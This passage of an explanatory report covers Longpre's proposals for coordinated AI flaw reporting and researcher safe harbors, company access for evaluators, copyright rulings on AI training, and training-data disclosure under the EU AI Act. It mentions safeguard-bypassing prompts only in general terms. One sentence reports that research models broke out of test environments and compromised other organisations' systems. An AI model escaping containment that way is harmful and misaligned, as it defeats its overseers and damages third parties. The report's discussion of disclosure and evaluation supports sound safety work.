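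He also said in the talk that there were no safe harbors for these other flaws. That was too strong, since his 2024 paper credits OpenAI with a partial one.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that bypasses the safeguards on models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Longpre, who used a similar example, said that people who find a flaw now tend to keep quiet, email one company or post it on social media "so they don't get scooped". If the researcher emails only Meta, the other three companies may never hear about the flaw, while a public post would reach people who want to abuse it at the same time as all four companies.

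Under the proposal, the researcher would fill in one form. Longpre and Appel list its contents in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: the systems tested, the time, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it and the policies it violates. The researcher would also state how often the prompt works, because a flaw that appears on every attempt is more urgent than one that appears once in a thousand attempts.

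The form would go to a new body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, which would forward the report to all four developers and to companies the researcher might not know about that build products on their models. The center would also set a publication date and handle requests for more time. Each developer would try to reproduce the flaw and fix it, and the researcher could follow its progress, anonymously if necessary. The center would then publish the report.

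### Misuse, overload and leaks

Bad actors could claim to be researchers to gain the protection of a safe harbor. Longpre answered in 2024 that the conditions are verifiable and "do not protect malicious use". That works fairly well for lawsuits, because a court can look back at whether someone reported the flaw or exploited it. It works less well for account suspensions, because a company watching an account in real time may see the same requests from a researcher as from a criminal. Registration helps only if the institution has vetted the researcher properly.

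A wrong guess also does more harm now than it did when Longpre made the proposal. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz recounts how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. A company has good reason to be slower to trust a stranger with such a model. The 2024 team acknowledged that others might weigh the risks differently and called for more evidence on the trade-off.

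A second problem is the volume of reports. A standard form makes a report easier to sort and reproduce, and one shared report could replace a dozen emails. But easier reporting should also bring in more reports, which someone has to read. The 2024 paper suggests that companies were already behind with applications to their researcher access programmes because they had assigned few staff to them. Longpre's proposals would require companies to spend more, which may be why he puts so much effort into making the form quick to check.

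Publishing a flaw could also help people exploit it. The center would reduce this risk compared with a social media post, because it would withhold the details while companies worked on a fix. But it would also send a dangerous report to many recipients, any of which could leak it, and some companies might need far longer than others to fix the flaw. Longpre and Appel recognise that early disclosure is riskier when several systems share a flaw. They would let the center set longer delays for sensitive reports, which seems sensible, though a company could keep asking for extensions to avoid embarrassment.

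### What companies have adopted

The campaign had made modest progress by mid-2025. OpenAI had broadened its safe harbor, and Longpre said in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were starting to offer bounties for some AI flaws. He also told Stanford HAI that the flaw-reporting framework couldn't exist only on paper. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) reported in April that his team planned a prototype website and was discussing a pilot of the coordination center with partners. In July, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues invited people at a machine learning conference to try the flaw report form.

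Since then, the most visible access the companies have granted has gone to a few evaluators they chose themselves. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, later went further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact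 confidential information and ask for delays.

The comparison between these arrangements and Longpre's demands is this report's, not his. The arrangements give a few people much deeper access than he asked for. His safe harbors cover models that the public can already use, so they wouldn't have helped anyone investigate the 2026 break-ins, which involved research models inside the companies. Embedded evaluators might catch such an incident. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knew about the break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them.

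But the companies still choose who gets access, which the open letter objected to. In Longpre's terms, the embedded evaluators are closer to second parties than third parties, even when the companies can't veto what they publish. Four organisations also can't supply the range of languages and professions that he wants from outsiders. A doctor who notices that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Swahili needs permission to keep testing and somewhere to send the result, and METR's access to Anthropic gives her neither.

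## Copyright disputes and disclosure of training data

Longpre campaigns openly for researchers' access, but he is much more guarded about whether AI companies may legally train on other people's work. He and his colleagues wrote in the 2024 audit that they "do not prescribe legal or ethical answers". He has mostly supplied evidence that lawyers on either side could use and argued that companies should disclose what they train on.

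### Fair use and the market for the original

AI companies in the United States usually defend their training as fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts weigh four factors, according to the law firm Reed Smith: the purpose of the use and whether it transforms the original, the nature of the original, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. No single factor decides a case, but the last matters most here because publishers complain that chatbots compete with them.

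On The Stack Overflow Podcast, Mahari distinguished pre-training data from fine-tuning data, which developers use later to shape how a model responds. People generally create pre-training data for purposes other than AI, such as informing newspaper readers, but they generally create fine-tuning data solely to train models. A developer who copies fine-tuning data without permission is therefore using it for its original purpose, which weakens a fair use defence. Mahari expected exceptions among pre-training sources whose markets suffer badly.

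He also said that even if training is fair use, a generated picture that closely resembles an artist's work may still infringe copyright, and that a company that uses the picture in an advertisement is in a different legal position from someone who hangs it at home.

### What people asked ChatGPT

Longpre's own contribution to the fair use debate is a comparison between the websites that supply training data and the requests people make to ChatGPT. The requests come from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share. The audit team grouped 100 of them by hand according to the user's task. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label 1,000 conversations using the categories they had developed for websites. (Longpre said on the podcast that the team "manually went through hundreds, thousands of the logs", which overstates the manual part.)

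News sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens in the head sample of C4, which consists of the sites that contribute the most text to that corpus. However, fewer than 1% of the requests concerned news or current affairs. Over 30% asked for creative writing such as stories, poems and role-play, which is scarce on the websites. Sexual role-play made up 12% of requests, though developers had filtered most sexual content out of the corpora. Longpre put coding at about 8–10%.

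If hardly anyone uses ChatGPT for news, few people use it in place of a newspaper, and the newspaper's market may be fairly safe. Longpre and colleagues say the mismatch between chatbots' training sources and their uses might suggest that chatbots don't compete directly with many of those sources, but they warn against concluding that it strengthens the case for fair use. The volunteers reached ChatGPT through a site for AI developers, so they may have been unusually technical or keen to test its limits. The data cover one product between April 2023 and May 2024. News articles may also have informed answers that the team classified as general information.

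Longpre said the chart of these results was probably one of the paper's most controversial. He suggested that people rarely asked about news because ChatGPT's knowledge stopped at a cutoff date. Chatbots that search the web don't have that limit, so the 1% figure may already be badly out of date.

The contrast between 40% and 1% also depends on the head sample, since news makes up only about 11.5% of C4 as a whole, by the audit's estimate. Even a small share of requests can do a lot of damage to news sites. If a chatbot answered, hypothetically, a billion requests a day, 1% would be 10 million, and some of those users might otherwise have visited a news site.

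The figures could also help OpenAI in a dispute with one copyright owner, such as a newspaper, but hurt it in a dispute with another, such as an author. Longpre agreed with the podcast's host that people who ask for code are probably drawing on Stack Overflow's material. Novelists could cite the 30% of requests that are for creative writing as evidence that chatbots compete with them. The comparison covers only websites, but developers have also trained on books.

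### What the courts have decided

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training took roughly the approach that would make such evidence relevant. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal search engine on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion.

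Ross's search engine showed users only passages from public court opinions, never the headnotes, and Ross argued that this made its use different from Westlaw's. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court replied that both companies used headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross had also advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross.

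Ross's finished product competed with Westlaw, so it fell under the exception Mahari allowed for. Otherwise, his distinction would seem to favour Ross, because Westlaw's editors didn't write headnotes to train AI. The case suggests that a product's purpose can matter more than why someone created the data.

The ruling may not extend to chatbots. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the case didn't involve generative AI. Before the hearing, Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) pointed out that Ross competed with its source more directly than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI did. Lawyers still expect other cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms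 in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

The trial judge, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, had also found the case difficult. In February 2025, he said that "a wise man knows when he is wrong" and reversed much of his 2023 opinion.

Two rulings from June 2025 did concern generative AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each depended on the facts before the judge.

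In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. Anthropic, which now employs Longpre, settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement was approved in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). A settlement binds only the people it covers, so it leaves open whether other companies may train on books.

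In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won because the authors who sued had too little evidence of harm to their market. The judge thought better evidence might have changed the result, since large numbers of AI-written books could hurt authors' sales even if none copied their work. Under this theory, called market dilution, the WildChat figure for creative writing is a bigger problem for AI companies, because authors wouldn't have to show that a reader chose a chatbot over a particular novel.

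The largest pending case combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the New York Times and the Authors Guild. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that in September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide on fair use without a trial. He had not ruled by mid-November.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. Several of the outside briefs supporting OpenAI dispute the market dilution theory. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, counts more briefs on the publishers' side. More cases will follow whatever Stein decides. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* records eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

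Longpre has not publicly backed either side in these cases, as far as his papers and interviews show. On the podcast, he mentioned the Times lawsuit only to say that the problems with training data existed before the lawsuits drew attention to them.

### The case for documenting training data

Longpre takes a much firmer position on disclosure. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers can't use data responsibly if nobody has recorded where it came from. Developers often lose the original records when they combine hundreds of datasets into one.

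The clearest example from Longpre, Mahari and colleagues is LAION-5B, a widely used collection of images and captions. Its hosts withdrew it after people reported that it contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse. By then developers had trained models on it, and *How to Fix Data Authenticity, Data Consent & Data Provenance for AI*, the group's shorter policy brief, points out that nobody has a reliable way to remove data from a trained model. Better records would have let developers check the sources before they spent money on training.

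Missing records cause other problems. Developers may break licences that forbid commercial use, or train models that reveal personal information. Creators can't find out whether a company used their work, which they need to know because a copyright claim depends partly on whether the accused had access to the original. The team compare four kinds of remedy:

| Remedy | Examples | What it helps with | Main weakness |
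|---|---|---|---|
| Content authenticity | Watermarks, signed records inside image files | Tracing a single file | Works poorly for large compilations |
| Opt-in and opt-out tools | robots.txt, Spawning's Do Not Train registry | Recording consent | Developers can ignore it |
| Documentation standards | Datasheets, Data Nutrition Labels | Describing a dataset in detail | Uneven adoption and accuracy |
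| Libraries of datasets | Common Crawl, Hugging Face | Searching many sources | Must trade off size, detail and accuracy |

The last row includes the team's own project. They describe Common Crawl as accurate and vast but short on detail, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, as vast but often wrong because volunteers write its descriptions. They rate their own Data Provenance Initiative as accurate and detailed but small because experts have to do the work by hand. That seems fair, though they have an obvious interest in the comparison.

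They propose connecting these four remedies instead of adding a fifth. A developer who combined two datasets could then work out the licence terms of the result from the records of both.

They ask regulators to fund this work, require standard documentation and set minimum standards for major developers. They also want regulators to consider a legal safe harbor for companies that disclose their data, because companies now have a "perverse" incentive to hide it. They say companies with good business reasons for secrecy should at least publish aggregate statistics about their sources.

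### The EU's training-data summary

The European Union's AI Act now requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including an open-source model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. In April 2024, Longpre and colleagues expected the Act to require a summary of copyright-protected data, but the final law covers all training content.

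In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for the summary, with three parts:

- **General information.** The provider names itself and the model, lists the types of data and gives their size in very broad bands. For text, the top band is anything over 10 trillion tokens.
- **Sources.** The provider names the large public datasets it used and discloses whether it used licensed, user or synthetic data. If it crawled the web, it names its crawlers and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
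- **Processing.** The provider explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Providers don't have to list individual works, the smaller domains or the copyright owners who sold them licences. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the Commission the power to enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

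Some early summaries came from developers who were already open about their data, such as Hugging Face for its SmolLM3 model and the Swiss universities behind Apertus. They had trained largely on public datasets, so they could name and link to them. Their summaries are a poor guide to what a company with a secret training set will publish.

Longpre does not appear to have commented publicly on the template, but it could help his research. The 2024 audit used public corpora in place of commercial training data, and on the podcast he could say only that the underlying crawl was "likely to be not too dissimilar" from what big companies can get. A list of a company's top domains would let researchers check that similarity and repeat the audit on the sites the company used.

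### Opt-outs under the EU code of practice

EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the owner has expressly opted out. To help AI developers comply with this law and the AI Act, the Commission oversaw a voluntary code of practice. Developers who sign its copyright chapter promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs.

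The code gives robots.txt, a voluntary convention, some legal weight. In Financier Worldwide's *Data scraping, AI and the battle for the open web* (2025), the lawyer Jo Levy contrasts this with the United States, where courts have treated robots.txt as a request. The code also makes the IETF's work on new opt-out vocabulary more important, because signatories may have to obey whatever the IETF adopts. Levy lists the 2024 audit among the evidence that supporters of opt-outs use.

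She objects that robots.txt can block prices and other material that copyright doesn't protect, as well as posts that a platform hosts but doesn't own. Longpre and colleagues also noted that it can block such posts.

EU law treats researchers differently from companies, which matters more for Longpre's argument about researchers. Universities and other research organisations may mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, even when the owner has opted out. But websites can still keep them out with blanket blocks and technical barriers.

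### Objections to disclosure

Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. The template partly addresses this objection by letting a company withhold its licensing partners, filtering methods and the exact proportions of its data. A rival would probably learn more from those details than from a list of large websites, many of which every developer already crawls.

Legal exposure is a more serious worry. *Bartz* depended partly on where Anthropic got its books, so a company with pirated material in its training set has good reason to fear publishing an accurate summary. The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues suggest would ease that fear, but they don't define what it would cover. If it barred copyright owners from suing over anything a company disclosed, creators would learn that the company had used their work but have no legal recourse. A narrower version that protected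 companies only from penalties for past failures to keep records would be fairer to creators, but it would give companies much less reason to disclose.

Small teams could struggle with the paperwork. Longpre and colleagues admit that an "overly onerous framework" could impose excessive costs on researchers and small developers and benefit large companies, an outcome Longpre warns about elsewhere. The template's shorter domain list for small companies should help, and a team that trains only on well-documented public datasets has little to write. The burden falls hardest on teams that never recorded their sources, whose practices Longpre and colleagues most want to change.

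Rights holders have the opposite complaint, that the summaries are too coarse to act on. A large company that crawled two million domains would have to name only 200,000 of them, and a small company that crawled the same domains would have to name only 1,000. The beekeeper would almost certainly not find her site on either list. A novelist would have even less to go on, because a summary might name a dataset that contains her book without mentioning the book.

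A summary may only need to provide a lead for the New York Times, which can afford to sue and ask a court to order a company to hand over the details. That doesn't help the beekeeper, and Longpre and colleagues' position supports her, since they call it critical to know which works a training set contains. The template roughly provides the aggregate statistics they wanted from secretive companies as a minimum, but it falls well short of the searchable records they proposed.
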